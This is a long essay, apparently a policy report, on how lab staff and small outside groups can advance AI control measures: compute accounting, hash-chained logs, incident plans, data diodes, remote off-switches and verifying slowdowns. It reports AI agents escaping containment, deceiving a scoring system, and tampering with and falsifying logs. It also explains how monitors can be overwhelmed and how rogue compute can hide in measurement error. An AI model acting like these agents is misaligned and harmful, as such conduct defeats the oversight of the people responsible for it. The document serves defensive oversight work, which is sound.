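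There is some evidence for both. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the letter on 4 August in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 12 September, taking its central phrase from the staff statement and linking to it. Amodei no longer asked only for the option to slow down. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, first by admitting outside evaluators and then by coordinating among themselves and between countries. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

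This is unusually clear evidence that a staff statement supplied a phrase, but not that it changed Amodei's mind. He says two things convinced him, the acceleration of AI progress since roughly the summer and the Hugging Face incident. The case still counts slightly against the fear that mild wording makes stronger demands impossible, since a much stronger demand followed within seven weeks.

The request went largely unanswered. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, and the accord that he and six companies signed later that month deals with each company's own controls. By early December, the US government had not publicly started the kind of international effort the signatories wanted.

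### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Staff at Google and OpenAI had published a very different letter in February. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In "We Will Not Be Divided", the employees urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

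The letter gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February, and Engadget soon afterwards reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The letter eventually had nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The staff's effort still failed. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Google followed about two months later, on terms that some legal experts considered even more permissive. Altman did apologise for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but customers were already boycotting ChatGPT, so the staff can claim only some of the credit.

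| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who had to act | The signatories' own employers | The US government |
| Request | Refuse two military uses of AI | Support tools for slowing AI development |
| Signatures | Nearly 1,000 | More than 1,300 |
| Signed anonymously | About half | 24% at launch |
| Employers' response | Both signed deals with the Pentagon | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
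| Main request met by December | No | No |

The number of signatures is evidently a poor guide to the result. The February letter asked two companies to give up business and anger the government, which had just threatened Anthropic for doing the same. The July statement asked a third party for something that two of the employers already wanted. Staff seem to have understood the difference, since a much larger share of signatories hid their names in February. Organisers can treat the share of anonymous signatures as a rough measure of how much the employer would lose by agreeing to a request.

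### Whether labs need their staff enough to listen

The argument that AI lab staff have bargaining power depends on how few people have their skills. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, written in early 2025, a venture capitalist who invests in AI recalls an expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers received $5 million a year or more. A lab can't quickly replace such people, so it has to care what they think. *Researchers United* concedes that executives still control the budgets and that no single employee may be able to stop a release.

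A threat to resign matters to a company roughly as follows:

expected cost = number of people × months to replace each × loss per month × P(they really leave)

Suppose ten researchers threaten to leave over a contract. Each would take six months to replace, costing the company $5 million a month, and the company thinks there is a one in four chance that they mean it. The expected cost is 10 × 6 × $5 million × 0.25 = $75 million, so the company would lose less by keeping a contract that brings in $100 million. If it were certain they would leave, the cost would be $300 million and it would lose less by giving the contract up. These numbers are illustrative, but organisers may find it easier to make a threat more believable than to recruit more people to it.

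The clearest example of staff succeeding by acting together is from November 2023, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat credible, and Altman was back within days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google did not renew the contract.

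Google's staff had much less influence in 2026. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven. She said that organising was harder because Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees' position. Rivals had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, so refusing would have put Google at a greater disadvantage than in 2018.

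Turner reached a similar conclusion before he began. He judged that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but that it might listen to ten who were hard to replace, or even to Jeff Dean alone. Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal. Dean had left Google by early August, although its chief executive tried to keep him. No public evidence shows that he left because of the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned in October over the military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Both left after the decision, when Google no longer had anything to gain by giving way.

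Automation may reduce staff's leverage much further. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that as AI systems do more of the work, labs will have less reason to please researchers and more reason to please shareholders. In the example above, cutting the time to replace someone from six months to one would reduce the expected cost from $75 million to $12.5 million. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* adds that when employees lose their jobs, the lab also loses the oversight they provided, such as the chance that one would alert journalists or the authorities. This matters especially for a lab takeover, because an AI system that does the research unaided has fewer people to deceive.

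Automation may not reduce every employee's influence at the same rate. For a while, a researcher who directs hundreds of AI agents may be harder to replace than one who wrote code alone. The twelve-month estimate is also a guess, and the July statement suggests that Anthropic's staff still had plenty of influence after Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. But employees should make any demands now, including for compute accounting or tamper-evident logs, since such measures remain in place after the people who asked for them have left.

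### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it.

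Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one before starting. Geoff Penington of OpenAI had also mentioned antitrust when he signed the July statement.

The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This matches American law, which generally lets competitors petition the government together but forbids them to agree to limit competition. "Pacing the Frontier" was fairly safe legally because it was a request to the government. "We Will Not Be Divided", which the suit doesn't concern, was riskier in form because it urged two competitors to refuse the same customer's terms together.

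Employees of rival labs can organise petitions, discuss published research and compare safety methods. They should avoid discussing release dates, training schedules, prices and pay, and avoid any promise that one lab will slow down if another does. The legal risk is greatest for managers, who may be able to commit their companies, but messages between junior staff can also be used as evidence in court.

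Under competition law, engineers from three labs could probably work out a common method for matching processor time to authorised jobs, since it would slow nobody down and they could publish it for anyone to use. Telling each other how much processor time their labs had would be riskier, because competitors use such figures to predict each other's plans. A nonprofit can collect the figures and publish only a combined result, but it needs legal advice too, because rivals can also reach an illegal agreement through a go-between.

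## Putting measures into practice inside a lab

An employee with the right permissions and a few free weeks can put some measures into practice without a petition. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, considered how much such employees could achieve in an unsympathetic company. His scenario, *Ten people on the inside*, drew detailed objections, some from people who knew how hard it is to change anything in a large company.

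### Ten employees in an unsympathetic company

Shlegeris describes four levels of commitment to reducing the risk from misalignment. The most careful companies would write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He describes such a company as wanting the chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use to be below 1%, and below 5% even if a system tries pretty hard to defeat the safeguards. A company at the second level is fairly reasonable but in too much of a hurry to implement safeguards carefully. A company at the third level is in a hurry, bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. The fourth level is a war for survival, in which the people in charge are as willing to lose to an AI as to their enemy.

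The ten employees work for the hurried company that makes little effort. Like many start-ups, it lets people build what they like, so the ten can work fairly freely as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. Their measures have to be cheap and very easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues will undo anything that slows them down. The ten can still use complicated methods if only their own team has to deal with the complexity.

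Within those limits, they could collect evidence that the company's systems are dangerous, install safeguards, or do alignment research aimed at producing a model that people could reasonably trust with more of the work. Shlegeris would set priorities according to how far ahead the company is. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own and leave research for the public good to people elsewhere. If their company is far ahead, safety staff at the slower labs should do research that the ten can import. One reader doubted that the ten could collect much evidence of danger, because the company might block the research or its publication.

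Rohin Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, raised the more basic objection that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. He thinks people who believe otherwise underestimate how complicated a large company's systems are. Even asking a colleague for information is a burden. Another reader agreed, saying that engineers usually move on once a system just about works, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Someone else replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most.

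Shah then allowed an exception. The ten could monitor the company's own use of its AI systems after the fact, by reading records of what the systems had done. This would make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, especially if the analysis also produced information the company wanted. The exception is large, because compute accounting and tamper-evident logs both work from records, and an incident plan takes up other people's time mainly during rehearsals. Such measures detect trouble instead of preventing it, so they are most useful while an AI system would still need days or weeks to do serious harm.

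Shah doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much, and one defender of the scenario accepted that at least some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

### A budget of 3% or 0.3%

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's compute, a figure that a commenter persuaded him to go up to. The commenter started from 1%, since the ten would be 1% of about 1,000 researchers. He raised it because much of what the ten want, such as some monitoring of internal use, would look sensible to people who don't care about misalignment. Shah also started from 1%, but lowered it to about 0.3%. He argued that safety researchers don't usually run the largest experiments, and that the company should expect their work to be less useful to it than other people's, since otherwise the other people would already be doing it.

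For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute, the disagreement is between $300 million and $30 million. Whether this matters depends on the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August adds about a fifth to the compute cost of the work it covers. If the ten had to pay for monitoring at that price, their budget would limit them severely:

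| Share of compute | Budget | Work they could monitor | As a share of all the lab's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $300 million | $1.5 billion | 15% |
| 1% | $100 million | $500 million | 5% |
| 0.3% | $30 million | $150 million | 1.5% |

Shah didn't think the difference was crucial, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. He is probably right about accounts, logs and plans, which depend far more on engineers' time than on processors.

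OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how far a safety team's resources can fall short of what it was promised. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that. Executives routinely rejected its requests for extra processors. Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation puts the team's share of compute at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024.

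The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it didn't strictly promise all the compute to Superalignment. And the phrase "secured to date" fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, although the company would go on buying processors. If OpenAI had given 5% of that level every year while its total compute doubled annually, the share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth, and come to 1.3% of all its compute over the four years. One reader of Shlegeris's scenario similarly said that 3% of a lab's compute is probably more than OpenAI had promised.

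If a team with a co-founder in charge and a public promise got 1–2% of compute, ten employees with neither should probably plan on Shah's 0.3%. They should also ask for a number of processor-hours per quarter rather than a percentage, because people can dispute what total the percentage refers to.

More compute for safety may become available after a public failure. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its compute from training towards safety, according to a summary of the interview (*Media Monitor*, 2026). This is well above even Shlegeris's figure, but it followed two months of damaging disclosures about OpenAI's agents.

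### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the processor time a lab has available with the time its authorised jobs used. Suppose a lab has 20,000 processors, which provide 480,000 processor-hours a day. An engineer adds up the hours that authorised jobs used that day and gets 471,000, leaving 9,000 unaccounted for. That is 1.9% of the total, but it equals 375 processors running all day. If one copy of a large model needs eight processors, that is enough to run 46 copies.

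To produce these figures, the engineer first needs a complete list of the lab's processors. The list should come from purchase records and a physical count rather than from the software that assigns jobs, because any machine missing from that software would then be missing from the accounts too.

Next, the engineer measures how long each processor was busy. An AI system that controlled a machine could falsify the machine's own reports, so the engineer checks them against electricity meters, since a busy processor draws much more power than an idle one. The engineer also needs a list of authorised jobs, each with its purpose, expected hours and approver. A script can match these jobs to the measured hours, and somebody investigates any hours left unmatched.

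Most of the remaining hours will have an innocent explanation. Suppose the meters show that processors were idle, broken or under repair for 7,000 of the 9,000 hours. For the other 2,000 hours, the equivalent of 83 processors running all day, processors were doing work that nobody can identify. Whether this is worrying depends on measurement error. If the measurements are accurate only to within 1% of the total, they could be wrong by 4,800 hours, and the 2,000 hours might not exist. An unauthorised job could then use nearly 200 processors all day without standing out.

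Measuring for longer helps if the errors are random. A typical random error of 4,800 hours a day, averaged over 30 days, shrinks to 4,800 / √30 ≈ 876 hours a day, or about 37 processors. A rogue deployment on 83 processors would probably show up if it ran all month, but not if it ran for two days. Averaging doesn't correct a meter that always reads 1% too low, so the engineer should also run some jobs of known size and check the meter readings against them.

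Even very good accounts leave room for a small rogue deployment, but they limit how large one can become before anybody notices, and four copies of a model can do much less than 46. They also don't reveal unauthorised work inside an authorised job. If 1% of the authorised time went to something else, that would be 4,710 hours a day, all matching an approval. Comparing each job with similar ones would expose the crude cases, but somebody has to check what the jobs did to find the others.

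Most of the burden on other people comes from labelling their compute jobs. The engineer can avoid much of it by filling in the purpose and approver automatically from the project that pays for each job, and asking people only about the exceptions. The accounts may also save the company money. If they revealed waste worth 0.5% of a $10 billion annual budget, cutting it would save $50 million a year, more than Shah's estimate of the ten employees' entire budget. An engineer who wants approval for compute accounting should probably mention the savings first.

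### A tamper-evident log

AI agents have already tried to tamper with logs of their behaviour. METR and Redwood Research found that agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 did this as part of their attempts to deceive the system scoring them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Anyone with permission to edit an ordinary log file can remove a line without leaving a trace.

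A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The log stores a fingerprint with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

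h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and somebody alters entry 400. The correct value of h(400) changes, so h(401) changes too, and so on up to h(1000). An auditor who recomputes the chain will get a final value that doesn't match the stored one. Deleting entry 400 has the same effect.

On its own, this catches only careless tampering. A system that could rewrite the whole log could also recompute the last 601 fingerprints in well under a second and leave a chain that looked perfect. The lab therefore has to store the latest fingerprint outside the company, for instance by sending it to an outside evaluator every hour. If anyone rewrites the log after that, its final fingerprint will no longer match the evaluator's copy.

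A SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a day of hourly fingerprints comes to only 768 bytes. Fingerprints reveal practically nothing about the entries, so the lab doesn't have to share any trade secrets. Web browsers already rely on public logs built on a similar principle to expose fraudulent website certificates.

If the lab lodges a fingerprint every hour, a system would have up to an hour to alter an entry before the fingerprint left the building. Lodging one every minute would cut this to a minute and take almost no extra resources. Somebody also has to recompute the chain regularly, or a mismatch will go unnoticed. A mismatch shows only that something changed, so the lab needs a separate copy of the log to find out what.

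Checking the log's chain of fingerprints can't reveal an action that was never logged or an entry that was false when it was written. Entries should therefore come from a point that every action has to pass through, such as the software that carries out an agent's commands, and never from the agent's own description of what it did. Compute accounting can also help reveal missing entries, because an unlogged job still uses processor time. Special hardware could make the records even harder to alter, but it needs more research.

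### A written incident plan

Someone who finds a rogue deployment through a log or a set of accounts at three in the morning may not know whom to call. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, expects controls to fail at some point. In *Control & Computer Security*, a fireside chat with Shlegeris about what AI companies could learn from government security, he says he thinks organisations should have crisis plans for losing control of an AI, as they do for ransomware or hurricanes.

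One employee can draft such a plan in a week or two, though it needs management's approval before anyone can rely on it. It should fit on two pages, because people will read it in a hurry. It should start with the triggers, which should be specific enough that nobody has to debate whether one has occurred. For example, the plan could apply when unexplained processor time stays above 1% for three days, when a log fails its check, or when a model tries to access a system without permission. Each trigger needs its own response, since pausing one job is a much smaller step than stopping every model in the company.

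The plan then names the people who may shut a system down. One of them should always be on duty and able to act without asking a manager, and they should all know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm. False alarms are fairly cheap. At $10 billion a year, the lab's compute costs about $1.1 million an hour, so needlessly pausing a job that uses 5% of it for two hours wastes about $114,000. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute just to investigate the July incident, and even the lower figure would pay for 35 such pauses.

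Staff trying to stop an AI system need a way to reach each other that doesn't depend on it. If a lab's AI agents can read its email and chat channels, staff can't safely organise a response there. A printed list of phone numbers and a phone service unconnected to the company's network would give them an alternative at very little cost. Because AI can imitate voices, the people on the list should also agree on a phrase that proves who they are, and keep it off their computers.

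Busy people tend to skip rehearsals. On 20 September 2026, a model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

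OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. It then expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if a serious violation looks likely (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). The September alert easily met that target. A target for the time from the alert until the system stops would be more useful, and a lab can measure that time in a rehearsal.

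A good rehearsal includes a failure. The organiser might tell the person on duty that the automatic shutdown hasn't worked, and time how long it takes to stop a harmless test job by hand. It also helps if the staff don't know the date in advance. Kelly gives the example of American airport security, which tests its screeners by sending forbidden items through. Shutting down a whole data centre from a distance raises further engineering problems, which are better suited to a research group.

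Finally, the plan should cover the days after a shutdown, including who preserves the logs, who may approve a restart and who informs any outsiders affected. People easily forget to inform outsiders. The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system, according to *Media Monitor*.

### How measures fail after somebody installs them

Shlegeris expects colleagues to roll back any measure that gets in their way. Kelly saw similar pressure in government, where he says most minor violations come from people taking shortcuts to get their work done. Government staff do accept strict restrictions. Kelly couldn't take his phone into the office and never worked from home during the pandemic. Shlegeris thinks engineers at technology companies are too spoiled to accept similar ones.

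The ten employees can make a measure less likely to be rolled back by running it on their own projects for a month and fixing whatever annoys them most. The best time to propose a measure, as with briefings and joint statements, is often just after an incident. OpenAI accepted a 20% overhead on some of its most important work a month after the Hugging Face breach, and it would probably have refused in June. But if the ten push too hard, the company may conclude that people who worry about misalignment always cause trouble and stop hiring them, as one reader of Shlegeris's scenario feared.

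A team can also lose access to the information it needs. The same reader had heard that companies already restrict what one part of the organisation knows about another. Safety staff would then have to ask somebody in every risky project to run checks for them. Shah thinks this can happen without anyone intending it, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the company works at it. In the worst case, a handful of trusted people could use AI to run the most advanced project in secret, and the ten might not know it existed.

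American agencies deal with this problem by giving their insider-threat teams, which look for staff who leak secrets or commit sabotage, access to all the relevant data. Kelly describes these teams as a fraction of the size of the main security programme. The ten employees could similarly ask for permanent permission to read job records and logs. They should ask at the start, while the request still looks routine.

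Another common failure is not acting on alerts. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, before the July breach. OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

A monitor that produces too many alerts makes this more likely. Suppose a lab's agents take a million harmless actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. That makes 1,000 false alerts a day. If ten people can each examine 20, they will leave 800 unread, and a real alert will probably be among them. To keep up, they need a monitor that wrongly flags only one action in 5,000, or a first check that discards four out of five false alerts without discarding real ones. OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine possible concerns, which should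 help, but it also has more and more to examine. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Every remaining alert should have a named owner, and should pass to somebody else if the owner hasn't responded within about half an hour.

### Reorganisation and OpenAI's Preparedness team

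A company can also lose a safeguard by reorganising the people who look after it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August, in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story. In both accounts, senior people are in charge of separate risks, so much of the dispute is over whether a team still exists after its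 work is divided this way.

Dividing the work may even have been sensible. As The Next Web points out, warnings sent to a central team may go no further, and the people who build a system know it better than people who only write assessments. OpenAI also slowed its next model in early August because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so somebody there could still slow a model down after the reported change. But outsiders and the company's own staff have a harder time holding anyone accountable when no single team is responsible for the decision.

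Kelly thinks a slightly independent team, not necessarily the security department, should run an insider-threat programme, for the same reason that companies keep their audit committees separate. This separation seems right for decisions about whether to stop a system, because someone responsible for a release date has a reason to keep going. It matters less for routine work, such as matching processor-hours and sending fingerprints to an evaluator. The ordinary infrastructure team can safely do that work, and is likely to survive most reorganisations because the rest of the lab depends on it.

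Measures that depend on one influential person are especially fragile. Kahn's sources said that when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led Superalignment, stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. An incident plan can avoid some of this fragility by assigning each duty to a job title, with a named deputy and a successor in case the company abolishes the job. After any reorganisation, the employee who wrote the plan should ring every number on its contact list.

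## Research and investigation by small outside groups

Lab employees can install compute accounting and tamper-evident logs because engineers already know how to build them. Other measures still need research, and a lab in a hurry may never assign anyone to do it. A few people outside the labs can do some of this research and give a lab a nearly finished measure. Outsiders can also investigate what went wrong inside a lab, but only if the lab gives them access.

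### From an idea to something a lab can install

Log storage that an AI system can't tamper with would be a good first project. If a lab gives an outsider fingerprints of its log, the outsider can detect that an entry was changed, but the original may be gone. A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, could protect the original. It uses an optical fibre with a light source only at the sending end and a sensor only at the receiving end. AI agents on the sending side can add entries to a log on the receiving side, but have no path back to alter or delete them. Armed forces and some operators of critical infrastructure already use such devices.

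The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows why a lab might want one. Before OpenAI copied the messages its agents had exchanged, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. Greenblatt and his fellow investigators thought the agents probably hadn't materially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. In October the evaluator METR argued that labs should treat the tools they use to observe AI behaviour as critical to security, according to METR's *Updates*.

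The group should start with a one-page requirement that somebody else could test. For example, it could require that nobody on the agents' side, even with administrator access, can change an entry once it has crossed the diode. It could also require the store to lose fewer than one entry in ten million and to reveal every loss. An engineer at a lab should check the numbers, since outsiders may misjudge how much a lab logs.

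The prototype then has to deal with the main technical obstacle, which is that the sender never learns whether an entry arrived. Ordinary networks rely on acknowledgements, and a diode blocks them. The sender can instead number the entries and send each one twice. Suppose the connection loses one message in 10,000 and the lab logs a billion entries a day:

entries lost with one copy = 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴ = 100,000

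entries lost with two copies = 10⁹ × (10⁻⁴)² = 10

Gaps in the numbering show which ten are missing. The second calculation assumes that losses are independent, but a faulty cable may well lose both copies. The sender should therefore wait a few seconds before repeating an entry.

People who didn't build the prototype should test it. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same to OpenAI's monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities in both cases. If one or two people can find vulnerabilities in a frontier lab's systems in three weeks, a prototype built by three people almost certainly has weaknesses too.

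A pilot needs only one partner and one small computing cluster. A university or a start-up will probably agree sooner than a frontier lab, and a month of use there would give the group data to show a lab. The group and its partner should decide beforehand what would count as failure, because otherwise the group will be tempted to explain away every problem.

Finally, the group hands over the design with a parts list, installation instructions, the tests and a list of known weaknesses. An engineer who has never met the group should be able to install it from the documents alone. Somebody at the lab also has to agree to maintain it. This stage is dull, and researchers who would rather start something new may skip it.

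Even a good diode would leave two problems. Analysts increasingly need AI to search large logs, so the protected side needs its own processors and a safe way to send findings out. A diode also preserves false entries along with true ones. Greenblatt estimates that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts from the July incident, all on a small scale.

### A remote off-switch

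Data centres often have an emergency button that cuts the power, but staff may need to cut it from far away. A remote switch needs a receiver, and any connection to the outside could give thieves a route to the model's weights.

A diode that lets commands in and nothing out would remove most of that danger. If the receiver also recognises only one command, an intruder who reaches it can only turn the data centre off. The receiver should work through a mechanical relay, because an AI system might be able to alter software.

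Operators would then get no confirmation that the shutdown had worked. They could measure the building's electricity use from outside, or allow a very slow return signal. If the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, a thief would need this long to copy them:

| Speed of the return signal | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 billion bits a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 million bits a second | 93 days |
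| 1 bit a second | About 250,000 years |

A connection limited to one bit a second is fast enough to confirm a shutdown and far too slow to steal a model. It could still leak a 256-bit password in under five minutes, so the electricity meter is a safer way to confirm a shutdown.

The switch also needs people authorised to use it. Suppose any two of three keyholders can order a shutdown, and each is reachable 95% of the time. The chance of reaching at least two is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 99.3%. With only two keyholders, who must both agree, it is 0.95² ≈ 90%. A third keyholder makes a false shutdown slightly easier to cause, but seems well worth having. However, these figures are only valid if the keyholders are independent, and one AI system might deceive two of them at once.

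In 2025, James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a much more ambitious design called Guillotine. A control program would isolate the model, and the hardware would be designed so that the model couldn't study or subvert its controls. Physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power stations could mechanically disconnect the network cables or even flood the data centre.

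The parts of a simple off-switch already exist, and the remaining work is mostly combining them and testing the result. The switch has to stop the backup generators and batteries as well as the mains supply. Engineers also need a way to restore the machines afterwards without restoring whatever the AI changed. A small group could try all of this on a single rack of processors. Turning everything off for two hours would cost the previous section's lab, which has a $10 billion compute budget, about $2.3 million, so its first full test should probably cover only one building.

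### An AI system running outside its lab

An off-switch does nothing about an external rogue deployment, whose copies may be running in several countries without the lab knowing where.

In 2025, RAND published work on how governments can prepare for a loss of control over AI. It covered detecting such an emergency, escalating it to people with authority, and containing the system, and it recommended agreeing on warning signs and responsibilities beforehand. In a separate paper, RAND's Michael Vermeer considered three last resorts: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. It was unclear whether any of them would work, and all three seemed likely to do great damage, which is a strong reason to catch an external deployment while it is small.

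Even then, catching most of the copies isn't enough, because a surviving copy may be able to spread again. One company that doesn't answer its emergency line could undo the work of all the others. If copies run at 20 processor-rental companies and each company has a 90% chance of finding and removing the copies on its machines, the chance of removing them all is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. If each company's chance is 99%, the chance of removing them all rises to 82%.

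In July 2026, even the two companies most directly involved in a break-in at Hugging Face had trouble working out what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder, and the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

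A small group could draft a shared emergency plan for AI labs and companies that rent out computing power, to be used if a model escapes. Like a lab's own incident plan, it would need a list of contacts and a way to verify requests, but it should also specify what a lab must tell the others about the escaped model. The group could then run a half-day exercise in which a lab reports an escape outside working hours. This work needs almost no new technology.

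Other parts are harder. A rental company can't easily recognise a model from its traffic or processor use, and no lab wants to hand over the weights for comparison. It is also unclear who could order a company to cut off a customer on suspicion, particularly in another country. A group with a good lawyer might make more progress on that question than a group of engineers.

### Verifying a slowdown

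Measuring how fast rival labs' models improve is the most obvious way to check whether the labs have slowed down, but it is difficult even for evaluators with excellent access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult it is to measure a lab's rate of progress. METR's staff saw internal data on test scores, compute and staffing, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main calculation gave 1.9, and other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If a lab promised to slow down from twice its old pace to one and a half times, both speeds would fall within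 METR's range, and nobody could confidently say whether the lab had kept its promise.

It is probably easier to verify what goes into AI development, above all compute. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record what is in their memory, so that inspectors could examine a sample of chips and check whether their owner had declared the training run. The chance of finding at least one chip from a secret run is:

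P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a secret run uses 1% of the chips, inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching it. If it uses 0.1%, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This only works if the sample comes from a complete list of chips, so a hidden data centre would defeat it. Compute accounting inside a lab would help complete the list but wouldn't reveal buildings the lab hadn't declared.

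In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify an international agreement on AI, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They noted that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. A small group could help by building one monitoring device and inviting others to try to defeat it. But even perfect control of compute wouldn't fully determine the pace of AI progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same processors.

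Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of outsiders "verifying" slowdowns is premature, because the science of loss-of-control risk is young and companies seldom make claims standardised enough for an outsider to prove or disprove. Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, but she works at METR, so her scepticism about what evaluators can do deserves extra weight. A group that turned one vague company promise into a claim with an agreed test would help supply what she thinks is missing.

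### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the software scoring their work.

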